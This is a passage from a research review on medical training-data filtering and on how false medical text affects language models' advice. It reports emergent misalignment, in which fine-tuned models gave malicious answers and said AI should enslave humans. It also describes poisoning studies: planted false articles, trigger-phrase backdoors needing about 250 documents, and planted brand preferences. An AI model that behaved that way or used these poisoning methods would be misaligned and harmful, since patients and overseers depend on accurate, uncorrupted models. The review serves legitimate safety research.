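### Essential-Web

*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) is a corpus of 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens, with 12 labels on each document. Anyone who wants a medical corpus can extract one with a short query on those labels, without training a new classifier.

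Three of the labels give the subject in increasing detail, using a scheme like a library's classification system. Two describe the type of page, two describe the kind of knowledge and thinking it shows, and two record any damage from text extraction. The other three cover depth of reasoning, the education a reader would need, and technical correctness. The large model Qwen2.5-32B labelled about 100 million documents. The team used a sample of these documents to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which labelled the whole corpus in about a week on 512 chips.

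The technical correctness label is the closest thing to a check on accuracy in any of these general-purpose corpora. It has five levels, from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct", and an extra option for documents that can't be judged. But the definition of the top level mentions formal proofs and precise calculations, which suits mathematics better than medicine. The small model also has no access to guidelines, and probably has too little medical knowledge to detect many errors. It may well give a high rating to any page that sounds technical.

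Hojel and colleagues tested the labels against those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For technical correctness, the small model's kappa was 0.72 on a random set of documents. This measure is generous because each model could give two labels, and one shared label counted as agreement. The larger model used to train it reached only 0.52, its lowest result for any of the 12 labels. Six people also labelled 1,150 documents, but only for subject, page type, reasoning and education level, so neither a physician nor anyone else checked the correctness labels.

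To select medical text, they kept documents that met four conditions:

- The subject is medicine, combined with a science such as biology or chemistry or with a second branch of medicine.
- The page is academic or reference material, and not a news story, blog, forum thread, tutorial or product page.
- The text shows at least basic reasoning.
- The correctness label is "highly correct" or "exceptionally correct".

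This left 235 million documents totaling 433 billion tokens. A leaflet on feeding a sick child could fail the first condition if its second subject was cooking.

A smaller version of the dataset adds the DataComp-LM classifier at its usual threshold, which leaves 81 million documents and 205 billion tokens. The classifier rejected about two-thirds of the documents, even though all of them had already been labelled scientific, reasoned and highly correct. If those labels are even roughly right, this filter, which favours chatbot-like text, discards a lot of sound medical text.

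To compare the datasets, Hojel and colleagues trained a model with 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens of DataComp-LM's general corpus. They then trained separate copies on another 80 billion tokens each, from either that corpus or one of the medical ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five tests.

| Final training data | CareQA | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | MMLU (medical) | Average |
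|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM, general | 26.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 70.6 | 31.0 | 37.2 |
| TheBlueScrubs | 25.1 | 32.2 | 25.3 | 69.2 | 25.7 | 35.5 |
| Essential-Web medical | 27.7 | 32.5 | 28.1 | 67.0 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| Essential-Web medical, plus DataComp-LM classifier | 31.5 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 68.6 | 39.2 | 40.4 |

All five benchmarks are exam-style tests. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, MedQA resembles the US licensing exam, CareQA consists of healthcare exam questions, and the MMLU questions cover subjects such as anatomy and genetics. PubMedQA pairs the abstract of a study with a question whose answer is yes, no or maybe. None of the tests requires the model to advise a patient.

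The 8.6% improvement over the earlier best claimed in the abstract is the relative difference between average scores of 40.4 and 37.2, or 3.2 percentage points. The earlier best was the general corpus, and TheBlueScrubs scored lower. TheBlueScrubs was at a disadvantage because it has only 24 billion tokens, so training would have had to go through it more than three times. About half of the gain comes from the MMLU questions. Several of the other scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

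The labels alone did not produce this gain. Without the DataComp-LM classifier, the medical selection averaged 37.0, slightly below the general corpus. Hojel and colleagues also didn't train a model on a selection that ignored technical correctness, so we can't tell whether that label helped.

### Medical vocabulary and exam questions

Huang and colleagues compared filters directly, using French web pages about health. For one filter, they adapted FineWeb-Edu's 0–5 scale from school lessons to medical education. For another, they measured medical-term density, the share of a document's characters that belong to medical terms:

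density = characters in medical terms / all characters

For each filter, a new model was trained on 20 billion tokens and tested on seven tasks. The results for each task were rescaled to run from 0 to 100, then averaged across tasks. A score of 81 therefore means that a model did well compared with the others, not that it got 81% of the answers right.

| Documents kept | Aggregate score |
|---|---|
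| All | 45 |
| Educational score of at least 2 | 48 |
| Educational score of at least 4 | 59 |
| Biomedical and clinical subjects only | 64 |
| Density of at least 20% | 71 |
| Density of at least 10% | 78 |
| Educational score of at least 4 and density of at least 10% | 81 |

Density was clearly the more useful measure. Adding the educational score may have helped a little more, but the standard errors are 4 points for the 81 and 6 for the 78, so the difference could be due to chance.

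These results don't measure the quality of medical advice, because the models are encoders, which analyse text but don't write it. In five of the tasks, the model had to mark items such as diseases and drugs in a French text, and in the other two it had to sort texts by specialty or type of diagnosis. An encoder learns by filling in blanked-out words, so it benefits from text with many medical words, whether or not the text is true.

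A false sentence can even score higher than its correction. In "Cinnamon cures type 2 diabetes, so stop taking metformin", the names of the disease and drug make up 24 of the 57 characters, counting the final full stop, a density of 42%. In "Cinnamon does not cure type 2 diabetes, so keep taking metformin", they make up 24 of 65, or 37%.

In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) selected web text by its resemblance to exam questions. They split general web text into 2 million passages and compared each with questions and answers from MedMCQA, MedQA and PubMedQA. For each of the three sets, they kept the half of the passages that were most similar in meaning. This cut-off is very loose. If 6% of the passages concern health, as in other web text, that is only 120,000 passages, so at least 880,000 of each million selected must be about something else. The reported total is 3 million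 passages, but some must be repeats because they came from a pool of 2 million.

Further training on this corpus roughly halved a very small model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 27.3 to 13.6. But its average score on three tests rose only from 29.9% to 30.0%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the form of medical language without the facts. A larger model might have learned more of the facts.

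*Baichuan-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Baichuan on its medical model, mentions a "medical quality score" and a "medical value score" that the company used to decide how often to sample each medical document. The report doesn't define either score, so outsiders can't tell whether either reflects accuracy. The company also reduced the share of health and wellness advertisements. Besides web text, it used more than a trillion tokens that medical experts assembled from over 200 sources, including textbooks, guidelines and patient cases.

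### What would a DISCERN filter remove?

A corpus builder could instead train a filter on DISCERN scores and keep documents rated "fair" or better (at least 39 out of 80 points). This filter would keep the cinnamon page, which scores 49, and remove the forum post about metformin and stomach cramps, which scores in the low twenties.

A filter that removed it would also remove most other patients' posts, including their accounts of side effects that a leaflet may cover in two words. These posts also show how patients write, with abbreviations such as "BM" for breast milk, which a model needs to learn to understand their questions.

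Filtering would also remove plain-language pages. DISCERN doesn't penalise simple writing, but a one-page hospital handout seldom has room for references, several treatments and a discussion of uncertainty. Even with a shorter checklist, the JAMA benchmarks, a filter that required a single point would delete at least half of the Swedish COVID-19 websites that Stern and colleagues rated. The remaining documents would tend to be longer and more technical, so a model trained on them might learn the medicine but get fewer examples of how to explain it.

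Quality filters probably also remove pages that quote a myth to refute it. These pages share most of their vocabulary with the pages they criticise, and a short denial from a health department covers none of the benefits, risks and alternatives that raise a DISCERN score. Removing them can increase the share of the remaining text that endorses the myth. In Dolma, an estimated 46,000 documents endorse a link between vaccines and autism, and about 102,000 oppose it. If a filter removed 30% of the endorsing documents and 60% of the opposing ones, about 32,000 and 41,000 would remain. The corpus would contain fewer documents endorsing the link, but their share of the documents that take a position would rise from 31% to 44%.

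A filter can discard good text on common subjects without much harm, but not on rare ones. FineWeb-Edu leaves out more than nine-tenths of FineWeb, and training on it produced a better model. If a filter wrongly deletes 1,000 sound pages about high blood pressure, thousands more will cover the same ground. But only a dozen or so documents in Dolma explain the hospital abbreviation "AVSS", and a filter that removed clinicians' informal writing could easily delete all of them.

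### Down-weighting, labelling and rewriting

Builders can avoid some of these losses by sampling doubtful documents less often (down-weighting) instead of deleting them. In the earlier example of a million medical documents, deleting everything the rater flags reduces the inaccurate share from 5% to 1.2%, but also removes 95,000 sound documents. Sampling the flagged documents at a quarter of the normal rate reduces the inaccurate share only to 2.2%, but any of those sound documents can still appear in training. Down-weighting is better when the rater makes many mistakes or the subject is rare, but deletion is safer for a document that tells parents to give a child bleach.

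Quality scores can also be used to choose which data to repeat. On general text, Baichuan found that repeating the best third of the data three times, or the best tenth ten times, gave better test results than only removing the worst. However, repetition makes a wrong score more harmful, because a false page in the top tenth would appear ten times.

Labelling documents instead of removing them lets whoever trains the model decide what to keep. Huang and colleagues released their French corpus unfiltered, with a subject, an educational score and a density for each of its 21.1 million documents. Their own filter keeps 2.1 million, but somebody building a chatbot for patients could use the same labels to make a different selection. Labelling is probably the best option for a public corpus, because users can ignore a bad label but can't restore a deleted page. However, the full corpus takes more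 storage, and the labels protect nobody if users don't apply them.

A builder could also put the label in the text itself, such as a note that a paper has been retracted, so that the model is trained on the claim and the warning together. The labels have to be right for this to work, because a note calling the cinnamon page "highly correct" would be worse than no note.

Rewriting can recover useful material from messy pages. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a mixture of rewritten documents and filtered originals scored 82 on the same kind of scale, compared with 57 for the original text alone. The results depended heavily on the instructions given to the rewriting model. In a smaller test, an existing method not designed for medicine produced text that scored well below the originals.

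But a faithful rewrite also preserves the source's errors. The promise about cinnamon would still be false, and probably better written. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the cruder kinds of planted text but kept about two-thirds of the claims written to change people's beliefs. Rewriting before filtering for quality could let more false claims through, since the Wikipedia experiment suggests that polished text is more likely to pass the filter.

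Baichuan reduced this risk by starting from better sources. It had a model write exam questions from textbooks, encyclopaedias and guidelines, answer them without seeing the source passage, and then correct its answers against that passage. The last step can catch the model's mistakes, but it can't catch errors or outdated information in the sources themselves.

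## Does false medical text in training lead to false answers?

In experiments, false medical text in training has led small models to produce false answers. When researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with false articles about vaccines, the share of its passages that were harmful rose from roughly 2% to 7%. But they planted the articles deliberately, and the model had no safety training, so the result may not hold for current chatbots or for ordinary mistakes on the web. Other experiments suggest that models learn a false claim most easily when few documents contradict it.

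### Planting false articles in The Pile

Alber and colleagues trained models from scratch on The Pile after replacing some of its text with false medical articles. They chose topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The technology site TechSpot reports that they picked 20 topics in each field, and that The Pile mentions these 60 topics more than 14 million times. The false articles covered ten topics per field, and the other ten served as controls.

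For each field, they trained one model on text that was 0.5% false and another on text that was 1% false, then compared these six models with one trained on clean text. All seven had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens. The percentages are shares of all the training text, according to the study's supplement. TechSpot describes them as shares of the text about a topic, which would mean far less false text. At 1%, a model trained on 314 million false tokens. The 50,000 articles for each field came to about 30 million tokens, so the model trained on each article about ten times.

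Alber and colleagues tested the models by having them continue short openings, such as the name of a drug followed by "risks" or "treatment". Clinicians who didn't know which model had written a passage judged whether it could harm a patient. The poisoned models wrote harmful passages more often, both on the targeted topics and on medical topics that the false articles didn't cover.

The team then looked for the smallest dose that had an effect, using vaccines as the subject and a model with 4 billion parameters that read 104.7 billion tokens. At 0.001%, the false text amounts to

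104,700,000,000 × 0.00001 ≈ 1,050,000 tokens

or about 1,700 articles of 600 tokens each. (The researchers' own figure, in a passage quoted by Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, is 2,000 articles.) At this dose, just over 7% of the model's passages were harmful, an increase of 4.8% over the clean model. The 4.8% must mean percentage points, because the clinicians reviewed only hundreds of passages and couldn't have detected a change from, say, 6.9% to 7.2%. The clean model's rate was therefore a little over 2%.

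More than nine in ten passages were still harmless, although Tangermann's headline says that the "whole thing becomes compromised". The size of the increase is also uncertain. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.038. If that comes from a two-sided test, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.3 to 9.3 percentage points. The evidence that false text can do harm is stronger at the higher doses.

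### Why exam scores didn't reveal the damage

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, including MedQA and PubMedQA. Alber and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on such tests to find a poisoned model.

Their own models are weak evidence for this, because they probably had too little medical knowledge to lose much of it. Even Hojel and colleagues' models, which were trained on far more text, scored only slightly above chance on MedQA.

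A study of GPT-4o, a stronger model, gives better evidence that medical exams can miss the harm from training on false medical text. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad medical answers barely changed its scores on medical exams. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples.) The harm came from what the models recommended when they wrote freely, whereas an exam question usually asks for the best of several listed answers.

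Alber and colleagues also tried to repair their vaccine models. They added an instruction to follow the best evidence, supplied relevant PubMed abstracts with the prompt, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful passages.

That doesn't show that the repairs are useless. The team tested the instruction and the abstracts on the model with the 0.001% dose, whose harm rate was only 4.8 points above the clean model's. Even a perfect repair would have made a barely detectable difference. The models also weren't trained to follow instructions, so an instruction to be careful was more text for them to continue.

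### Checking the output against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues had more success checking what a model writes against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triplets, such as a drug, the relationship "may treat" and a disease. Their graph contains 416,302 triplets from PubMed articles and abstracts.

GPT-4 first extracts triplets from the passage. A smaller model then finds the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the resulting triplet isn't in the graph, the check counts the statement as false. For negative statements, the check reverses the result. The graph has no entry for aspirin treating a hemorrhagic stroke (a bleed in the brain), so the check counts a statement that aspirin does *not* treat one as true.

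The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but it also flagged many harmless ones. The supplement reports that 80.3% of the flagged passages were harmful and that 78.1% of all the verdicts were right. These three figures fit together only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful. Out of 1,000, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 715 harmful passages | 657 | 58 |
| 285 harmless passages | 161 | 124 |

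The check therefore cleared only about 44% of the harmless passages. If it performed the same way on a model whose passages were harmful 7% of the time, it would flag 589 of every 1,000 passages, and only 64 of those would be harmful.

This kind of graph also leaves out most of what makes advice dangerous. "May treat" doesn't distinguish a drug that slightly lowers blood sugar from one that cures diabetes. If the graph contained a triplet linking cinnamon to diabetes through "may treat", the cinnamon page's main claim could pass the check. True statements missing from the graph, such as recent discoveries, would count as false.

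### Do ordinary web errors have the same effect?

The lowest rate of false articles tested in the vaccine experiment is close to the rate already found on the web. The experiment used about 1,700 false articles in 104.7 billion tokens, which is 16 or 17 per billion tokens. Dolma has an estimated 46,000 documents endorsing a link between vaccines and autism in 3,060 billion tokens, or 15 per billion.

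However, the planted articles were probably more effective than those documents. They were entirely about the false claims, while a web page may endorse one in passing. They also read like research papers, and nobody had rebutted them, whereas most Dolma documents that take a side on vaccines and autism reject the link.

A false claim may also have less effect on a model if the rest of the page suggests that the claim is unreliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) argues that false statements tend to occur together, so one false statement helps a model predict that the next will be false too. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events labelled "certain-false" appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so the result is weak evidence about misinformation.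 If the argument holds for medicine, an error on a good hospital website could do more damage than the same error on a page selling miracle cures.

Most of Alber's models had no training after pretraining, which is their largest difference from current chatbots. Developers normally follow pretraining with instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Graf and colleagues tested how instruction tuning changes the effect of planted text. They added statements favouring one brand over another, including Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's, to web text and trained models of five sizes on it. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured brand before and after instruction tuning on clean examples. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

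| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the planted text had a large effect on the biggest model, even at the lowest dose. Tuning removed most of that effect. The remaining 2 or 3 points are too small to interpret, since the test used only 20 comparisons for each of three brand pairs. The models are also tiny by current standards, and a preference between two good vaccines may be easier to remove than a false belief about one. Still, the result suggests that Alber's 4.8 points could overstate the effect on a finished chatbot.

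### Does the number of false documents matter, or their share?

A larger corpus reduces the threat from false text only if the harm depends on the share of documents that are false, rather than on their number. In that case, the number of false documents, whether from an attacker or a popular myth, would have to grow with the corpus to have the same effect.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set in which gibberish followed a particular trigger phrase. With 250 documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 weren't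 enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a sixth of the smallest share Alber tested.

The models in the experiment learned a response to a phrase that had no other use, so no clean document taught them to respond differently. A model trained on a false medical claim is also trained on accurate text about the same thing, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 false documents can corrupt any model on any subject, although it is often taken to mean that. Nearly every disputed claim that Jia and colleagues studied is endorsed by more than 250 documents in Dolma, yet the general-purpose models they tested usually denied such claims when asked directly. Souly and colleagues also found that more training on clean text gradually weakened a similar trigger, and they didn't test whether either trigger would survive safety training.

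When training text contains both true and false statements about the same fact, the share that are false seems to matter a great deal. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained four models that had already learned ordinary facts. The new text consisted only of statements about 52 facts, such as the capital of France, and they varied how many of the statements were false.

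| False share of the new statements | Answers that repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

The abstract says that a 50% false share was enough to change over half of the answers, but the results don't support this. As the false share rose, false answers replaced correct ones and the proportion of unclear answers stayed about the same, so the models didn't become less certain. The changes were also sudden, so a test partway through training could miss a falsehood that the model was about to learn.

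Churina and colleagues used a far higher concentration of false text than any web corpus would contain, and all their models had at most 7 billion parameters. But their results fit the idea that a model learns the majority view on a subject. Jia and colleagues' support ratios gave only weak evidence for this idea.

The consistency of the errors may also matter. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on problems that each appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would assign 50% of the probability to the right answers. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned them 59%. When the errors followed a pattern that a model could learn, the advantage of the right answers shrank or reversed.

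If this holds for medical text, scattered mistakes such as mistyped doses should partly cancel out because they differ from page to page, but a myth won't, because everyone who repeats it makes the same error. An auditor should therefore record whether the inaccurate documents in a sample agree with one another. If two corpora both have an error rate of 5%, the one whose errors mostly repeat a single unopposed myth is probably more dangerous.

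None of these studies settles how the number and share of false documents interact for a medical claim. A researcher could test this by planting the same false claim in corpora of different sizes and varying the number of documents that contradict it.

### A correct answer and a wrong decision

Most of these tests ask a model directly about the false fact. *Misinformation without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) examines whether the model's answer predicts what it does when a decision depends on that fact. Most of the facts in the paper aren't medical, and the main experiment uses capital cities.

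Researchers trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each country. Matched models received true statements instead. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the poisoned models ranked the false one above the true one in 95.8–100% of cases.

The models then supplied answers for a game with a board of eight cities, including the country's real capital and the false one. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule chose the city that best fitted the answers. The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matched models' answers did. The rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven, which partly explains why the increase was not larger.

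False training also caused errors beyond the planted falsehood. One model, Gemma-2-9B, chose the right card 88.1% of the time after truthful training and 61.7% after false training. The false capital accounted for less than half of that drop. The model's answers were often a mixture that fitted neither capital and pointed to a third city.

A model could pass the direct test and still make a bad decision. In one experiment with a lower dose, the smallest model favoured the true capital on that test in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which a correct choice changed to the false capital.

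Correcting a poisoned model could leave the same problem. In one set of runs, Tian and Rizoiu trained a poisoned model on the true facts until it favoured the right capital at least 96% of the time. Its accuracy in the game was then 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random, while a clean model given the same extra training scored 88.4%. In these runs, the false statements had replaced the true ones. When they were instead added alongside the true ones, as on the real web, correction restored most of the model's ability to play.

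A second study used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and only 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts asserted that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for the false number would have missed the other eight.

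The same could happen with a medical myth. A model might drop the claim that cinnamon reverses diabetes "in eight weeks" but keep the idea that cinnamon can replace a drug. A safety test should therefore include tasks such as drafting a care plan, as well as questions about the claim itself.

The capital experiment used a very high share of false text, about 35% of the training tokens in the runs for which Tian and Rizoiu report the share. The false statements were short sentences built from five templates, and longer, more varied text may affect decisions more. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models on 10,000 varied documents, including news stories and textbook passages, about a single false fact. These models used the fact in other tasks, such as debugging code, and often kept asserting it when a user objected.

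Tian and Rizoiu planted one medical falsehood, which was about the spleen. Afterwards, the model's score on a broad set of exam questions fell by 8 percentage points. A model trained on the truth about the spleen lost only 0.2 points less, so most of the loss came from the extra training. Without that comparison, the researchers would have attributed the loss to the falsehood.

### Fine-tuning on bad medical advice

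Fine-tuning takes far fewer examples than pretraining, so a bad set of examples can do more damage. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, an earlier version of the GPT-4o study, found that harmful recommendations became more common as the share of bad examples rose. Larger models may be at greater risk, since *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more readily. This is compatible with the findings of Graf and colleagues, who planted their text in pretraining and fine-tuned on clean examples.

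Training a model on bad advice about one subject can also change its behaviour on others. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with harmful medical advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also with risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Across the three kinds of advice, the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to general questions up to 40% of the time. One plausible explanation is that a model can fit thousands of examples of harmful advice most easily by answering like someone who doesn't care about the user.

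In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models on different mixes of correct and incorrect advice. Broader misbehaviour appeared once incorrect examples made up between a quarter and three-quarters of the mix, depending on the subject. Training on a few hundred good examples then reversed it.

Those shares are far above any plausible error rate for the health text in a pretraining corpus, and the examples were conversations in which an assistant gave the bad advice. Ordinary web errors therefore seem unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. The risk is more realistic for a company that fine-tunes a medical chatbot on answers scraped from a forum or written by another model. It may have only a few thousand examples, which physicians could check one by one.

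### Outdated guidance and an invented disease

Some false answers come from text that was once correct. *Facts Fade Fast* tested this with questions based on systematic reviews, including 512 on which the medical consensus had changed. All eight models relied on outdated knowledge for some answers.

If models tend to follow the majority of documents, they can be expected to repeat old medical advice after guidance changes. Years of articles supporting the old advice are already in the corpus, and very few support the new advice at first. Removing unreliable websites wouldn't solve the problem, because much of the old advice comes from good journals and hospitals. TechSpot notes that even PubMed contains treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

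A chatbot's false answer is hard to trace to its training data because many people hold similar false beliefs and write about them. An invented fact avoids this difficulty. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania and posted fake papers about it online in 2024. Several well-known chatbots later described it as real.

The case shows how easily an invented disease can reach patients, but it doesn't show that the chatbots learned about it in training. Some of them repeated it within weeks, probably too soon for a new model to have been trained on the papers, so they may have found the papers through a web search. To find out whether training was responsible, a researcher would have to switch off web search and compare a model trained before the papers appeared with one trained afterwards. The older model is needed because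 a chatbot may invent a plausible description of a disease it has never read about.

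## Does cleaner training data make medical advice safer?

No published experiment appears to have trained matched models on filtered and unfiltered medical text and compared the safety of their advice. In the closest experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small model on doctors' answers to patients. The model replied safely to 38% of test questions after training on unscreened answers, and to 75% after training mostly on answers that another model had rewritten to be safer. But the rewriting changed more than the errors, and fine-tuning is a much smaller step than pretraining.

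### How researchers measure advice safety

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, describes it as 5,000 health conversations, most of which came from language models, with 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples: a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

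score = points earned, after deductions / positive points available

A dangerous reply can therefore outscore a safe one. Suppose a patient asks whether cinnamon helps with type 2 diabetes. The criteria offer 30 positive points and deduct 8 for telling the patient to stop metformin. A thorough reply that earns 26 points but loses 8 for this advice scores 18/30, or 60%. A brief, safe reply that earns 15 points scores 50%. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* that HealthBench also deducts points only for errors that physicians anticipated.

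In OpenAI's tests on HealthBench, GPT-4o scored 32% and the later o3 scored 60%. A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, covers clinical tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0 on this harder test in April 2026, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. But Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to find the models' weaknesses, and that OpenAI built and ran the test.

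None of these scores is the percentage of safe replies, but researchers can get closer to that percentage by looking only at the points deducted. Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and graded its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim.

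*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured potential harm more directly. It based 100 cases on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A model makes a severe error if it recommends an action that all three considered severely harmful, or leaves out one that all three considered severely harmful to omit.

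In tests that ran until June 2026, 20 recent models and four clinical search tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Recommending nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, although the automated grader often counted advice as missing when a reply implied it without stating it. There is no obvious reason why removing false claims from a training corpus would reduce omissions, such as failing to recommend a test.

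Draelos and colleagues gave four chatbots 222 questions of the kind patients type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They marked an answer as unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient. They rated 5.0% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.5% of those from GPT-4o as unsafe. Several answers recommended giving water to babies, which can kill them. The answers date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models. Only one physician judged each answer, so the study doesn't measure how far physicians agree about what is unsafe.

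*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that rest on a misconception. It used 1,103 posts from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. In each case, the clinician had corrected the patient's assumption instead of simply answering. In an example modelled on these posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how to remove a splinter from her red, injured toe. She needs someone to examine her foot immediately, so instructions for removing the splinter would be unsafe.

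Sambara and colleagues gave 100 of the posts to five models. GPT-5 judged whether each answer corrected a false assumption and whether it still gave the advice that the patient had wrongly asked for. Its judgements matched physicians' judgements 93% of the time. The last column shows the results when the researchers told the models which assumptions were false.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Gave the unsuitable advice | Gave it even when told of the false assumptions |
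|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5 must have both corrected the patient and given unsuitable advice in at least 61 of its 100 answers. In the splinter example, it warned the woman not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to remove it. A model that gives unsuitable advice after correcting the patient already has the relevant fact, so training it on more accurate text would probably not solve the problem.

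### Why exam scores are a poor substitute

Most builders of medical data filters, including Essential-Web's, have tested them on exams rather than on the safety of medical advice. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) describes a filter for medical fine-tuning data that kept only examples whose reasoning led to the right answer. The model averaged 52.62% accuracy with the filter and 52.79% without it. The filter therefore reduced the amount of training with almost no loss of exam accuracy, but the model's advice could have become safer or more dangerous without affecting its exam results.

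A medical exam question contains everything needed to answer it. One that Draelos and colleagues reproduce gives a woman's age, symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and examination results, then lists possible explanations. A parent may ask only "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" The safest reply depends on the baby's age, since a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. A model can pick this rule from a list and still produce a reply that includes neither the rule nor a question about the baby's age. Missing questions of this kind were the most common fault the physicians found in the chatbots' answers.

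Exams also leave little room to detect improvement in the strongest models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models and reports that the best have largely mastered the older sets of medical knowledge questions.

Exam scores and safety may rise together across very different models, because a model that knows no medicine can't give good advice. This correlation doesn't help a corpus builder, who has to compare two models that differ only in their training data.

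### Fine-tuning on safer answers

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to making that comparison in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*. They began with about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from HealthCareMagic, a consultation website. GPT-5.6 Sol rated every answer for its risk to patients and classed only 27.68% as relatively safe.

The other 72% were not necessarily wrong. A model gave the ratings, not clinicians. The safety criteria cover overconfidence and practising medicine without a licence as well as misinformation, so a doctor's firm, correct diagnosis could score badly.

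GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote 45,000 of the answers to be safer, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites. Shi and colleagues built a safety set from the reviewed answers and 20,000 answers that their selection method had chosen. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of this set and 50,000 unscreened answers, keeping the number of training steps the same.

| Share of training from the safety set | Llama 3.1: HealthBench score | Llama 3.1: safe replies | Qwen3: HealthBench score | Qwen3: safe replies |
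|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.9% | 38.0% | 33.5% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 21.3% | 55.6% | 34.2% | 78.5% |
| 100% | 19.8% | 74.7% | 33.0% | 86.3% |

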